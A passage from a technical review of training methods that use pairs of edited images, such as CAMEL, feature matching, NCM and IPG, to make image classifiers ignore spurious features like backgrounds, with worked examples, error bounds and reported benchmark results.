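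Suppose a classifier gives the water and land versions of a gull probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 for "waterbird", and gives the original photograph 0.99. Then L_s is 0.063 and L_t is 0.243. The penalty is half their sum, 0.153, and most of it comes from the difference between the original photograph and the edits.

Goel and colleagues contrast this with the penalty in *AugMix*, which averages the original and all the edits. With many subgroups, the original would have hardly any influence, whereas in CAMEL it always has its own term. They also mention UDA, an earlier method that compares the original with each edit separately using a one-sided KL divergence.

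CAMEL adds λ times the penalty to a classification loss, which is the loss on the worst subgroup in each class, averaged over the classes. Computing this classification loss requires subgroup labels for the training images. A high score for the full method reflects this focus on the worst subgroups as well as the penalty.

### How much a prediction reveals about the subgroup

Goel and colleagues justify L_s in terms of how much information a prediction carries about the subgroup. They assume that every image has a counterpart with the same core features in each subgroup of its class, and call these images a coupled set. If we choose an image from the set at random and draw a label Ŷ from the classifier's probabilities for it, the mutual information between Ŷ and the subgroup Z, given the coupled set, equals the JS divergence of the predictions across the set. For a gull with probabilities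 of 0.9 over water and 0.6 on land, this is 0.063 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). Identifying the background with certainty would take ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so the prediction carries about 9% of the information needed.

Real coupled sets are rarely available, so CAMEL minimises the divergence on CycleGAN edits. For two subgroups, Goel and colleagues prove that

I(Ŷ; Z | coupled set) ≤ E( √L_s + √G₁ + √G₂ )²

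where G₁ and G₂ measure how far the generated images in each subgroup are from the real ones. The proof uses the fact that the square root of the JS divergence obeys the triangle inequality. It goes from the real water image to its generated version, then to the generated land image, and finally to the real land image. The middle step is √L_s. The two outer steps can't exceed √G₁ and √G₂, because a classifier's predictions can't distinguish real from generated images better than the images themselves allow.

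Even when a classifier's predictions agree perfectly on the edits, the guarantee is therefore useful only if the generator is good. With L_s = 0 and generator terms of 0.04 each, the bound is (0.2 + 0.2)² = 0.16 nats. If each term reaches about 0.17, the bound is 0.69 nats and rules out nothing. The proof also measures G₁ and G₂ with a discriminator that receives a real image together with its translation, but the experiments used the original CycleGAN, whose consistency losses compare pixels, so the bound does not strictly apply to them.

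Goel and colleagues also estimated the information directly. They trained networks to distinguish even from odd digits when most odd digits had a zigzag line through them and most even digits didn't. They then trained an extra output layer to predict from each network's features whether the line was present. The estimate was 0.67 nats for ordinary training, 0.33 for group DRO and 0.02 for CAMEL. These estimates are lower bounds, so the features could contain more information than the extra layer detected, but the difference is large.

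### Choosing the penalty weight

Values of λ from different papers are hard to compare because the distances have different scales. Kannan and colleagues found that most weights between 0.5 and 1 worked on SVHN, and that weights above 2 brought no benefit. *How to augment your ViTs?* takes λ = 12 from *AugMix* for the JS divergence, and Goel and colleagues found that the best values on their datasets were between 5 and 100. For the gull, the squared log-odds gap is about 50 times the JS divergence, which suggests that much of the variation in λ across these papers reflects the choice of distance.

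Ordinary validation data is a poor guide for choosing λ if it has the same spurious link as the training data. In the glasses test, the error rate on such data was 2% without the penalty and 13% with it, so choosing λ by validation error would mean using no penalty. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen suggest the largest λ that doesn't raise the validation loss considerably, and accept that the choice is somewhat subjective. An increase from 2% to 13% might already seem considerable to someone who doesn't know which shift to expect.

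Goel and colleagues instead choose λ by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which must therefore have group labels. The best value was 5 on CelebA and 100 on Waterbirds. A large λ also requires good edits, because it enforces any mistakes in them just as strongly.

### Constant predictions

A classifier that gives every image the same probabilities has a penalty of zero, whatever the value of λ, but it is not the best solution when core features are available. With two equally common classes, its logarithmic loss is at least 0.69 per image, while a classifier that uses only core features can also have zero penalty and a much lower loss.

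Training may nevertheless get stuck near the constant solution, because a strong penalty can suppress differences between predictions before the network has learned anything useful. Laine and Aila found that this happened easily if they increased the penalty's weight too quickly. They raised the weight gradually from zero over the first 80 passes through the data. Goel and colleagues likewise increased λ step by step when training on photographs of skin lesions.

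High invariance is weak evidence of a good classifier unless accuracy is high too. In one test in *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data* (2020), a network trained with a KL penalty had an invariance score of 1, but its accuracy was about 58.7% both on unaltered images and under the worst alteration.

Edits that change the correct label can help rule out the constant solution. *PACT* (2026), a method for tuning models that make decisions from text, penalises log-odds that change too little after such an edit. Constant predictions therefore incur the penalty. A version for images could compare a picture of a gull with a copy in which a robin replaces the gull.

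### Gradients through one half or both

Training can adjust the weights through both predictions in a pair, or treat one prediction as a fixed target and adjust the weights only through the other. Suppose a linear classifier represents each image by one number for the bird and one for the background, and its logit is their weighted sum. If the original gull is (1, 1), its edit is (1, −1), and both weights are 1, the logits are 2 and 0. The table shows how one gradient step on the squared gap between them changes the weights under each option, per unit of step size.

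| Gradients flow through | Bird weight | Background weight |
|---|---|---|
| Both predictions | 0 | −8 |
| The edit only | +4 | −4 |
| The original only | −4 | −4 |

When gradients flow through both predictions, the step changes only the background weight, because the images differ only in their background. When the original's prediction is held fixed as the target, the step also strengthens the bird weight, but the target is too high because half of the original's logit comes from the background. Holding the edited image's prediction fixed instead weakens the core feature along with the spurious one. The formulas for CoRe and CAMEL treat all predictions as functions of the current weights, so gradients flow through every image in a group.

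The closest experimental evidence comes from training with few labels. Laine and Aila's Π-model compares two current predictions for the same image. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) points out that the second prediction may be an unstable target because it can change quickly during training. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) adds that this instability limits what the network can learn from unlabelled images. Laine and Aila's alternative, temporal ensembling, uses an average of the network's earlier predictions as a fixed target. A later method, Mean Teacher, gets its target from a copy of the network with averaged weights.

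On SVHN with 500 labels, temporal ensembling had an error rate of 5.12%, compared with 6.65% for the Π-model. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the gap with 4,000 labels was smaller, at 12.16% compared with 12.36%. With all the labels, the Π-model was slightly better on both datasets. Temporal ensembling also averages predictions over many passes through the data, so these results don't isolate the effect of stopping the gradient. They suggest that fixed targets matter most when labels are scarce, so they may matter less for edited pairs, where both images usually have a label.

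## Matching features and gradients, and imposing hard constraints

Instead of comparing a classifier's outputs, a pair penalty can compare the features that its last layer receives. Other methods use pairs to guide the classifier's gradients, or replace the penalty with a constraint that the classifier must satisfy exactly.

### Matching features

Feature matching penalises the squared distance ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖², where φ(x) and φ(x′) are the lists of features for the two images in a pair. This is stricter than matching outputs, because a network can give two images the same output even when their features differ. Suppose a network has one feature for the bird and one for the background. It gives (2, 1) for a gull over the sea and (2, −1) for the same gull in front of a forest. A last layer with weights (1, 0) ignores the background, so a penalty on output differences is already zero. The squared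 feature distance is 4, so feature matching still pushes the earlier layers to stop detecting the background. Once the features match, the outputs stay equal even if someone retrains the last layer, but the features may be less useful for other tasks.

Like logits, features can shrink while larger last-layer weights keep every prediction the same. A low feature penalty therefore means little unless the features of images from different classes remain well separated.

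MatchDG, from *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2021), does not need edited images. It learns which images from different environments to pair, and penalises the distance between their representations. In *GRIT*, a rewritten version of *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*, Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025) point out that MatchDG's reported architecture has no layer after the representation. The penalty therefore acts on logits, so MatchDG is closer to logit pairing than its description suggests.

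The earlier version of the paper includes a more direct test of feature matching. Bai and colleagues removed the 240 Waterbirds training images that had unusual backgrounds and replaced them with edited images of other training birds. They then trained a ResNet-50 with a penalty on the distance between each original image's 64 features and those of its edit.

| Training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
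| Ordinary loss | 76.7% |
| Ordinary loss, more weight on rare groups | 85.6% |
| Feature matching | 87.2% |
| Feature matching, more weight on rare groups | 90.0% |

All four networks had the edits in their training set, so the first row is plain augmentation. Using the link between each edit and its original added 10.5 points. Reweighting gained almost as much without the link, because the rare groups consist of the edits. Adding feature matching to reweighting gained another 4.4 points. These are the best results over 300 passes through the data, averaged over five runs, so they are somewhat optimistic for every method.

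The same penalty also raised accuracy on rotated digits from 60.5% to 83.3%. The pairs showed a digit upright and rotated by 45 degrees, while the test digits were rotated by 90 degrees, so the invariance carried over at least partly to a larger rotation.

### Edits as positives in contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a network to give two related images, called positives, more similar features than unrelated ones, called negatives. If s₊ is the similarity between an image and its positive, and s₋ its similarity to a single negative, a common loss is

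ln(1 + exp(s₋ − s₊))

In practice the loss includes many negatives. An image and its edited version can serve as the positive pair. For example, the image could show a gull over the sea, its positive the same gull in front of a forest, and the negative a robin over the sea. The table gives the loss for three simple networks, with the similarity between two images set to 1 when the property the network detects matches and 0 when it doesn't.

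| Network detects | s₊ | s₋ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the bird | 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Only the background | 0 | 1 | 1.31 |
| Nothing (constant features) | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |

Unlike a feature penalty on its own, this loss is higher for constant features than for a bird detector, even without labels. But the negatives could include another gull, and the loss would then push the two gulls' features apart. Taking negatives only from other classes avoids this but requires labels.

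*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) proves that, under certain assumptions about how images are generated, training on pairs can recover the content that both images share. For edited pairs, this is everything the edit leaves unchanged, so a photographer's watermark counts as content if the edits replace the background but keep the watermark. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) also applies self-supervised learning to generated variants of images.

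### Gradient supervision

*Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel, 2020) instead uses pairs of similar examples with different labels. These pairs show which changes should affect the prediction, whereas edited pairs show which changes should not.

Their extra loss compares directions. Let v be the difference between the two inputs, and g the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to its input, which is the direction of change that raises the score fastest. The loss is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

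1 − g·v / (‖g‖ ‖v‖)

Suppose an edit turns a robin over the sea, (−2, 1), into a gull over the sea, (2, 1). The difference v is (4, 0). For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights. Weights of (1, 1) give a cosine with v of 0.71 and a loss of 0.29, and weights of (1, 0) give a loss of zero. The loss therefore discourages the classifier from using the background, even though the background is the same in both images. Since the cosine ignores length, shrinking the weights doesn't reduce the loss.

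This is a strong requirement, because the loss treats every direction that the edit didn't change as irrelevant. If the edit changes the bird's plumage but not its bill, the loss also reduces the classifier's weight on the bill, which is a core feature. A pair penalty has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't stop the classifier from using spurious features that the edits don't change.

Teney and colleagues found suitable pairs in existing datasets for visual question answering, image classification with several labels per image, and two language tasks. They report better results on test sets that differ from the training data.

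### Masked images and a pretrained teacher

Fine-tuning a pretrained network such as CLIP on a narrower dataset often makes it less robust. Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*, use altered images to limit this damage. They compare the responses of two networks to the same altered image, whereas a pair penalty compares one network's responses to two images. Their loss is

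ℓ(g(φ(x)), y) + β ‖φ₀(x̃) − φ(x̃)‖²

where φ₀ computes the features of the original pretrained network, φ those of the network in training, and g is its last layer. The altered image is x̃, and β is the weight of the second term.

To make x̃, they use a heatmap from the network being trained to estimate how much each image patch contributes to the label. They then mask either the most relevant patches, usually the object, or the least relevant, usually the background, and fill the gaps with patches from other training images. Masking the object generally gave the best robustness.

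If the original image shows a butterfly on a flower, the altered image may show only the flower, so training on it with the label "butterfly" would teach the network to infer butterflies from flowers. The pretrained network's features provide a target that doesn't depend on this label. If fine-tuning has already taught the new network to make this inference, its features should differ from the pretrained network's, and the loss penalizes the difference.

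Refilling matters because a mask may leave parts of a butterfly visible, and patches from other images make the butterfly harder to recognise. When the mask covers the background, both networks can still recognise the butterfly, so only a conflicting new background is likely to make them disagree.

Xiao, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and got higher average accuracy on five shifted test sets than earlier fine-tuning methods. If the pretrained teacher already uses a spurious feature, that feature is part of the target, so this loss can preserve robustness but is poorly suited to removing an existing bias.

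### An exact constraint on a linear classifier

Noisy Counterfactual Matching (NCM), which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2025, leaves a pretrained network unchanged and trains only a linear classifier on its features. It requires the classifier's score to be equal on both halves of a pair. If x and x′ are now the lists of features and θ is the list of weights, the constraint is

θ·(x − x′) = 0

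For the gull with features (2, 1) and (2, −1), the difference is (0, 2). The constraint becomes 2θ₂ = 0, which forces the background weight to zero and leaves the bird weight free.

Real pairs are less exact. Suppose the first image's features are misrecorded as (2.2, 1), perhaps because the edit slightly changed the bird's outline. The difference is now (0.2, 2), and the constraint 0.2θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 0 leaves weights proportional to (1, −0.1). The classifier still depends mainly on the bird, but if the true bird feature is 2, changing the background from sea to forest raises the score from 1.9 to 2.1.

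If a second imperfect pair has a difference of (−0.2, 2), only the weights (0, 0) satisfy both constraints, so the classifier can't distinguish any images. In general, enough noisy pairs will rule out every useful classifier if each imposes an exact constraint.

### Truncating the constraint

NCM solves this problem with a truncated singular value decomposition. It collects the differences within pairs in a matrix and finds the direction in which they are largest overall, then the direction perpendicular to the first in which they are largest, and so on. Each direction has a singular value that measures the overall size of the differences along it. NCM requires the classifier to ignore only the first r directions.

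For the differences (0.2, 2) and (−0.2, 2), the first direction is (0, 1), with a singular value of √8, or about 2.83. The second is (1, 0), with a singular value of √0.08, or about 0.28. With r = 1, the classifier ignores the background direction and keeps the bird direction. The two errors cancel exactly in this example, while random errors would cancel approximately, and more closely as the number of pairs grows.

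If the rank r is too small, some spurious directions remain, and if it is too large, the constraint starts to remove core features. On Waterbirds, Bai and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy first rose with r and then fell, while accuracy on data like the training set stayed stable until r reached about 128. In their main tests, they used validation data to choose r from values between 2 and 24.

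Removing the r directions from the features before training has the same effect as the constraint. If P is the projection onto those directions, the classifier receives (I − P)x instead of x. Any training method, including group DRO, can then use the projected features.

### The error bound

For logistic regression, the 2025 paper proves that

test loss ≤ training loss + ‖θ‖ √(λ₁D² + λₛ₊₁)

The λs measure the average squared change in the features between the training and test environments, along successive directions from largest to smallest. The number s is either r or the number of spurious directions, whichever is smaller. D measures the error in the estimated directions and lies between 0 and 1. If ε is the matrix of errors in the pairs, and the σs are the singular values the differences would have without errors, then

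D ≤ 2‖ε‖ / (σₛ − σₛ₊₁)

In the example with one misrecorded pair, ‖ε‖ is 0.2, σ₁ is 2 and σ₂ is 0, so D is at most 0.2, and its actual value is about 0.10. If every test background differs from its training version by 2, then λ₁ = 4 and λ₂ = 0, and the added loss is at most about 0.2‖θ‖. The second λ under the root matters when r is too small, because it measures shifts in the directions that the constraint misses.

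If the pairs are exact and cover every spurious direction, the test loss equals the training loss. Both losses could still be high, for example if the classifier is prevented from using colour but its features represent digits poorly.

The bound allows for errors that all point in the worst direction, so it doesn't show how random errors average out. *GRIT*, short for Geometric Robustness Invariant Training, keeps the projection but gives a new bound for independent errors that average zero and are equally large in every direction. Let ν be the variance of the errors divided by the strength of the weakest spurious signal in the pairs. With k pairs and d features, the cost of estimating the directions is at most proportional to

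(√ν + ν) √((d + ln(1/η)) / k)

where η is the permitted probability that the bound fails. Four times as many pairs halve this cost. This simple form holds only when k is at least d + ln(1/η), while the paper's main tests use 512 features and about 250 pairs. The full bound has another term for smaller numbers of pairs. It also includes an unspecified constant, so it is more useful for showing how the cost changes than for predicting an accuracy.

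### NCM on frozen CLIP features

The first round of tests used CLIP features. The table gives accuracy when the researchers chose settings using validation data similar to the training data.

| Method and pairs | Two-colour MNIST, test accuracy | Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9.3% | 78.1% |
| NCM, random pairs | 17.6% | 26.9% |
| NCM, nearest neighbours | 64.9% | 52.1% |
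| NCM, constructed pairs | 69.3% | 81.2% |
| MatchDG, constructed pairs | 18.1% | 53.6% |

Constructed pairs show the same digit in both colours or the same bird on two backgrounds. Nearest-neighbour pairs, which are different images with similar features, worked fairly well for digits but badly for birds, probably because two similar bird photographs still differ in the birds themselves. Removing those differences also removes core features, which would explain why random pairs did far worse than ordinary training.

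On Waterbirds, ordinary training also trained on the edits as labelled images, because the edits formed the rare groups in the training set. Its 78.1% therefore comes from plain augmentation, and NCM added 3.1 points. This gain is small compared with the ResNet-50's, perhaps because the CLIP classifier started from a higher baseline.

On two-colour MNIST, NCM and LISA both scored 69.3%. LISA creates new training examples by mixing selected images and has no pair constraint, so NCM's gain over the 9.3% baseline is weak evidence that constraints in particular help.

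Much of the difference between NCM and MatchDG on this dataset comes from how their settings were chosen. When the validation data was similar to the test data, accuracy rose from 18.1% to 67.2% for MatchDG, from 17.6% to 70.6% for NCM with random pairs, and from 69.3% to 71.4% for NCM with constructed pairs. As in the glasses test, ordinary validation data favours a weak penalty. NCM is partly protected against this because even the smallest rank in the search, 2, removes two directions completely.

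### A projection and a penalty on the same pairs

*GRIT* also compares the projection with a penalty on squared logit differences. In the two-pair example, the average penalty is

λ(0.04θ₁² + 4θ₂²)

A larger λ reduces the background weight θ₂, but because the pairs contain errors, it also reduces the useful bird weight θ₁. The projection sets θ₂ to zero and leaves θ₁ unchanged. In the paper's bound for the penalty, even the best λ leaves a term that more pairs don't remove, as long as their errors stay equally large.

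The table shows results for two of the eight training methods compared. Each row uses the same labelled images throughout, and the scores are averages over ten runs.

| Dataset and training method | No use of pairs | Penalty | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-colour MNIST, ordinary loss | 17.0% | 57.2% | 67.9% |
| Two-colour MNIST, group DRO | 30.9% | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| Waterbirds, ordinary loss | 52.7% | 66.8% | 70.1% |
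| Waterbirds, group DRO | 79.8% | 81.7% | 81.9% |

The projection beat the penalty in 15 of 16 comparisons, which is good evidence that a hard constraint works better on frozen features with pairs like these. The size of the gain is less certain. On Waterbirds, the projection added 17.4 points to ordinary training in the later version of the paper but only 3.1 in the earlier version, where ordinary training alone reached 78.1%. With group DRO, the difference between the projection and the penalty on Waterbirds was within the statistical uncertainty.

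In a test with digits and two colour cues, the penalty was competitive with the projection when there were few pairs, but with 4,096 pairs the projection reached 80.0% and the penalty 71.4%, as expected. The researchers built the features for this test so that the spurious directions were exactly linear, which suits a projection.

Pairs also need to cover the right features. In the UrbanCars dataset, both the background and a second object correlate with the type of car. Training with 256 pairs that changed only the background raised worst-group accuracy from 20.4% to 56.7%. Using 256 pairs that changed only the object raised it to 43.8%, and using 128 of each raised it to 71.9%. Background pairs alone also lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 68.4% on images where only the object was unusual. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows in a linear model how this can happen when the removed feature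 had been helping to counteract the remaining one.

### A corrective gradient

*Invariance Pair Guidance* (IPG; Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025 preprint, published in *Machine Learning* in 2026) uses pairs to train the whole network, whereas projecting fixed features doesn't change how the network extracts them. IPG adds a separate correction before each ordinary training step.

IPG's correction compares how much each feature contributes to each class's logit, which is the feature's value times its last-layer weight. Suppose both weights for one class are 1, and the two images in a pair have features (2, 0) and (0, 2). Both logits are 2, so a penalty on outputs is zero, but IPG still applies a correction because the contributions differ. If the weights are (1, 0) and the features are (2, 1) and (2, −1), the contributions are (2, 0) for both images. IPG then corrects nothing, whereas feature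 matching would still penalise the difference in the unused background feature. Logit attribution matching, a method from 2024, compares similar quantities.

The corrective loss has two terms. One is the average distance between the contributions for the two halves of each pair. The other penalises images of different classes whose contributions are less than a chosen margin apart, which keeps the features from becoming constant. The gradient of this loss, g_C, gives the first weight update.

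A second update uses the gradient of the classification loss, but IPG limits its length. Let δ be the fraction of pairs in the current batch whose two halves get different predicted classes. If δ is at least a threshold τ, IPG rescales the classification gradient to α times the length of the corrective gradient g_C. If δ is below τ, the classification gradient can be up to twice as long as g_C, and this cap has a minimum value so that training doesn't stop when g_C becomes very small. For example, if α = 0.1 and g_C has length 0.3, the classification gradient has length 0.03 when δ is at least τ and at most 0.6 otherwise.

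With α below 1, the classification gradient can't cancel the correction, even when the two point in opposite directions. Surner and colleagues prove that the corrective loss then falls at every step while δ is too high, provided the steps are small enough and the loss is smooth and convex. The losses of deep networks aren't convex, so although the proof supports the design, it doesn't guarantee this decrease for the networks in the experiments.

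The switch between the two cases also matters less than the description suggests. In the main tests on two-colour MNIST and Waterbirds, τ was zero, so the stricter limit applied at every step. On CelebA, τ was 0.001, so one disagreement in a batch of 128 pairs triggered the stricter limit.

### How many corrective pairs are needed

Surner and colleagues tested IPG with 40 to 1,208 pairs. They made the pairs by recolouring digits, pasting birds onto new backgrounds, and using an image editor to change the apparent sex of people in CelebA. In their version of Waterbirds, the training set has no birds on unusual backgrounds. The table gives test accuracy for MNIST and worst-group accuracy for the other two datasets.

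| Pairs | Two-colour MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 67.6% | 83.9% | 67.5% |
| 124 | 71.2% | 86.3% | 66.8% |
| 388 | 72.1% | 86.9% | 73.2% |
| 1,208 | 72.8% | 87.0% | 74.7% |

On MNIST and Waterbirds, 124 pairs (0.3% of the training images for MNIST and 2.6% for Waterbirds) worked nearly as well as 1,208. CelebA needed more pairs, and its results varied by six to nine points between runs, so the small drop in performance between 40 and 124 pairs means little.

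Ordinary training reached 16.1% on MNIST, 37.9% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA. The best competing method on Waterbirds, which uses language to direct the network's attention, reached 56.7%. But Surner and colleagues took the competing results from earlier publications, and none of those methods trained on these pairs as ordinary data. On Waterbirds, IPG's training data included images of birds on unusual backgrounds, which the competing methods didn't have, so its lead of almost 30 points doesn't show how much the corrective gradient adds to plain augmentation.

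On MNIST, IPG scored 72.8%, just below the 73.1% scored by both a network trained on grey images and DAIR, which combines colour augmentation with a consistency loss. IPG scored 3.5 points more than NCM (69.3%), but Surner and colleagues tuned IPG's settings on images from the test environment. NCM scored 71.4% with that kind of validation data, which cuts the difference to 1.4 points. The two methods also used different networks. On CelebA, IPG still scored lower than JTT (81.1%) and group DRO (88.9%).

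Another test applied the classification and alignment losses without limiting the classification gradient. Accuracy fell to 10.2% on MNIST and 33.1% on Waterbirds, but only to 72.2% on CelebA. The balance between the two losses therefore matters a great deal. The test is weaker evidence against feature penalties in general, because it gave the alignment loss no extra weight, whereas Bai and colleagues gave feature matching a weight of 500 in their ResNet-50 test. The limit on the gradient may mainly be a convenient way to balance the two losses automatically.

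IPG triples the compute needed for training when each batch contains as many pairs as ordinary images. With a quarter as many pairs per batch, it needs about 1.5 times as much compute as ordinary training, and accuracy changed by less than one point on all three datasets.

The quality of the pairs had a larger effect. On MNIST, accuracy was 72.8% with exact recolourings, 67.2% with similar images of the same digit, and 62.6% with random images of the same digit. Exact pairs were not available for CelebA. The image editor sometimes changed hair colour, which is the label, or altered skin tone, head pose and accessories. Surner and colleagues discarded obvious failures, but the remaining pairs still differed in more than one factor. In a separate search over settings, they got their best CelebA results when τ was about 0.5, which allows disagreement on up to half the pairs before the stricter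 limit applies.

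## Why a pair penalty can learn from fewer images

On Waterbirds, feature matching did better than plain augmentation with the same edited birds. An explicit pair penalty can help even after a network labels every training image correctly, partly because it strengthens a weak pair penalty already contained in plain augmentation. This helps most when labels are noisy and images are few.

### The penalty inside plain augmentation

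Suppose the loss is the squared difference between a classifier's score and the label y. If the original's score is s and the edit's score is s′, their combined loss under plain augmentation splits exactly into two parts:

(s − y)² + (s′ − y)² = 2(m − y)² + ½(s − s′)²

Here m is the average of the two scores. The term 2(m − y)² measures how far this average is from the label, and ½(s − s′)² is a pair penalty with a weight of ½. Adding a penalty λ(s − s′)² raises the weight to ½ + λ, and a hard constraint in effect makes it infinite. Under this loss, the methods differ only in how much weight they give to agreement between the two scores relative to fitting the label.

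With the logarithmic loss, the built-in weight changes during training. For two classes and a small gap between the logits, it is about p(1 − p)/4, where p is the probability at the average logit. It falls from 0.0625 at p = 0.5 to 0.0025 at p = 0.99. As a network becomes confident, augmentation therefore almost stops pulling paired logits together, while a penalty on the squared logit gap keeps the same weight. This would explain the large logit differences that remained within groups in Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's glasses experiment.

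*On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar result for kernel classifiers, which are linear classifiers on fixed features. To a first approximation, augmentation trains such a classifier on features averaged over the edits. A closer approximation adds a variance penalty whose strength depends on the data.

### Fewer directions to estimate

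*Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, a 2022 paper by Shuo Yang and colleagues, calculates how much a hard constraint saves in linear regression. The model is

y = Xθ* + ε

where X holds the N original images as rows of d numbers, θ* is the list of true weights, y is the list of labels, and ε is random label noise with mean zero and variance σ². Each original has α edits with the same label, and the edits don't change the true score. The number d_aug counts the independent directions in which edits differ from their originals. The excess error is the average squared difference between the estimated and true scores over all originals and edits.

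A hard constraint allows only weights that give every edit the same score as its original. This removes d_aug directions before fitting starts and leaves d − d_aug weights to estimate. A least-squares fit with k free weights mistakes an average of kσ² of the total squared noise for signal. Spread over N images, the excess error is therefore

(d − d_aug)σ²/N

Augmentation still estimates all d weights. The edits copy the labels of their originals, including the noise, so they don't average the noise away as newly labelled images would. The fit can use the edited directions to match some of this noise, and the excess error becomes

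(d − d_aug + d′)σ²/N

The extra term d′ lies between 0 and d_aug. Its exact definition is

d′ = tr{ Mᵀ(P_A − P_S)M } / (1 + α)

The matrix M repeats the list of N labels 1 + α times, once for the originals and once for each round of edits, and Mᵀ is its transpose. P_A projects onto the lists of scores a linear model can give the originals and edits. P_S projects onto only those lists in which each edit has the same score as its original, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula therefore measures how much repeated label noise a model can fit by scoring edits differently from their originals.

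For d = 30, N = 50, σ = 1 and d_aug = 25, the constraint has an excess error of 5/50 = 0.10. With an illustrative d′ of 10, augmentation has an excess error of 15/50 = 0.30. If d′ stayed at 10, augmentation would need 150 labelled images to match the error the constraint reaches with 50. Augmentation uses the additional images to learn that 25 directions don't matter, while the constraint gets this information from the pairs. Simulations by Yang and colleagues matched both formulas. CoRe's theorem for arbitrarily strong shifts also depends on removing directions, but it concerns the size of the shift, not the number of images.

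For networks with one hidden layer, the same paper's bound for the constraint grows with √((d − d_aug)/N). Its estimate for augmentation also includes a term that grows with √(d/((1 + α)N)), which dominates when each image has few edits. This comparison uses general bounds, so it is weaker evidence than the exact linear result, but it predicts that the constraint's advantage shrinks as the number of edits per image grows.

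### When augmentation does just as well

The size of d′ depends on the edits. Suppose a background feature has the value 1 and no effect on the true label, which is 0, but noise has raised the recorded label to 1. If the edit doubles the feature to 2, augmentation, which fits both copies by least squares, gives the feature a weight of 0.6. The constraint requires the same prediction for both copies, so the weight w must satisfy w = 2w, which makes it 0. If the edit instead changes the feature from 1 to −1, augmentation also gives a weight of 0, because the two copies' effects on the fit cancel.

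d′ is zero when the original and its edits average to zero in the edited directions. The simulations by Yang and colleagues doubled some features and reversed the sign of others, and d′ would have been zero if they had only reversed signs. Replacing the 25 features with fresh random values is an intermediate case. If these values average zero, the formula gives a d′ of about 12 with one edit per image and about 3 with seven. Augmentation's excess error then falls from 0.34 with one edit to 0.16 with seven, closer to the constraint's 0.10.

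*Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (Duan and Montúfar, 2025) proves that augmentation and a hard constraint can have the same best solution. The proof applies to networks without nonlinear steps, trained with the squared loss. It requires that the transformations form a complete cycle, such as rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, that they do not stretch the data, and that training includes every transformed copy of every image. Under these conditions, the solution with a penalty approaches the shared solution as λ increases.

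Duan and Montúfar tested this on 1,000 small MNIST digits, leaving out the nines because a rotated nine looks like a six. Late in training, augmentation, the constraint, and the penalty with a suitable λ all had similar accuracy. Augmentation took the most computation because it needed four times as many images. They warn that the solutions generally differ for other losses and more complicated networks. Background swaps also lack this structure, because there is no short, complete list of backgrounds.

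In the linear theory, the constraint has no advantage without label noise, because both excess errors are then zero. The advantage also disappears if a linear model can match the label exactly on every original and edit, since the two scores in each pair are then equal. The theorem therefore doesn't explain gains in a network that fits its training set perfectly. There, the penalty has to work through the remaining differences in confidence or by changing predictions on images outside the training set.

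### Averaging over transformations

Earlier theories treat augmentation as a way to reduce random variation. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) assumes that transformed images are exactly as common as the originals. Averaging the loss over the transformations then reduces its variance without changing its expected value. The reduction is largest when the transformed copies give very different gradients, so varied edits help more than similar ones.

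Chen and colleagues find no general ranking of augmentation and hard constraints. In one of their examples, the task is to estimate the average of random vectors of 100 numbers whose distribution stays the same when the order of the numbers is reversed. Augmentation halves the mean squared error, and a hard constraint gives the same estimate. In other problems the constraint does better. For example, if only one parameter value is compatible with the symmetry, the constraint finds it exactly, while augmentation generally only gets closer to it.

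Their main assumption is false for data with a spurious feature. In Waterbirds, gulls in forests are much rarer than gulls over water, and this imbalance is why the edits are needed. Their analysis shows that when the assumption holds only approximately, averaging reduces variance but also introduces bias.

Lyle and colleagues compare augmentation, which averages the loss over transformed copies, with averaging the predictions themselves. If a classifier gives a gull a probability of 0.9 over the sea and 0.6 in front of a forest, the average logarithmic loss is 0.308, while the loss of the average prediction, 0.75, is 0.288. For any convex loss, the loss of the average prediction is never higher than the average loss. Averaging predictions over a complete set of transformations also guarantees the same prediction for every transformed copy of a new image, but the classifier has to process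 all those copies at test time. For background swaps, this would require an image editor at test time.

Augmentation gives no such guarantee. Lyle and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits in four rotations and measured how much their predictions varied when the test images were rotated. As training went on, the variation became small on new digits but increased on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. The networks had learned to treat rotated digits alike, but not rotated images in general. The experiment didn't include a pair penalty, which could fail in the same way because it also acts only on training images.

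### A limit on what training pairs can teach

*A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (Shao, Montasser and Blum, 2022) proves that augmentation can need far more images than the best possible method, even when a perfect invariant classifier exists. Its example has 2k original images, each with one edited version. Every permitted classifier labels exactly k originals positive, and labels the other originals and all the edited versions negative. The only images that occur are the k originals that the true classifier labels negative.

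After seeing only a few images, a learner must still choose a permitted classifier with k positive labels, and many of these labels will probably fall on images that occur. The learner needs a number of training images proportional to k. But a method that checks the test image's edit can answer "negative" every time without any training, because no permitted classifier labels both an image and its edit positive.

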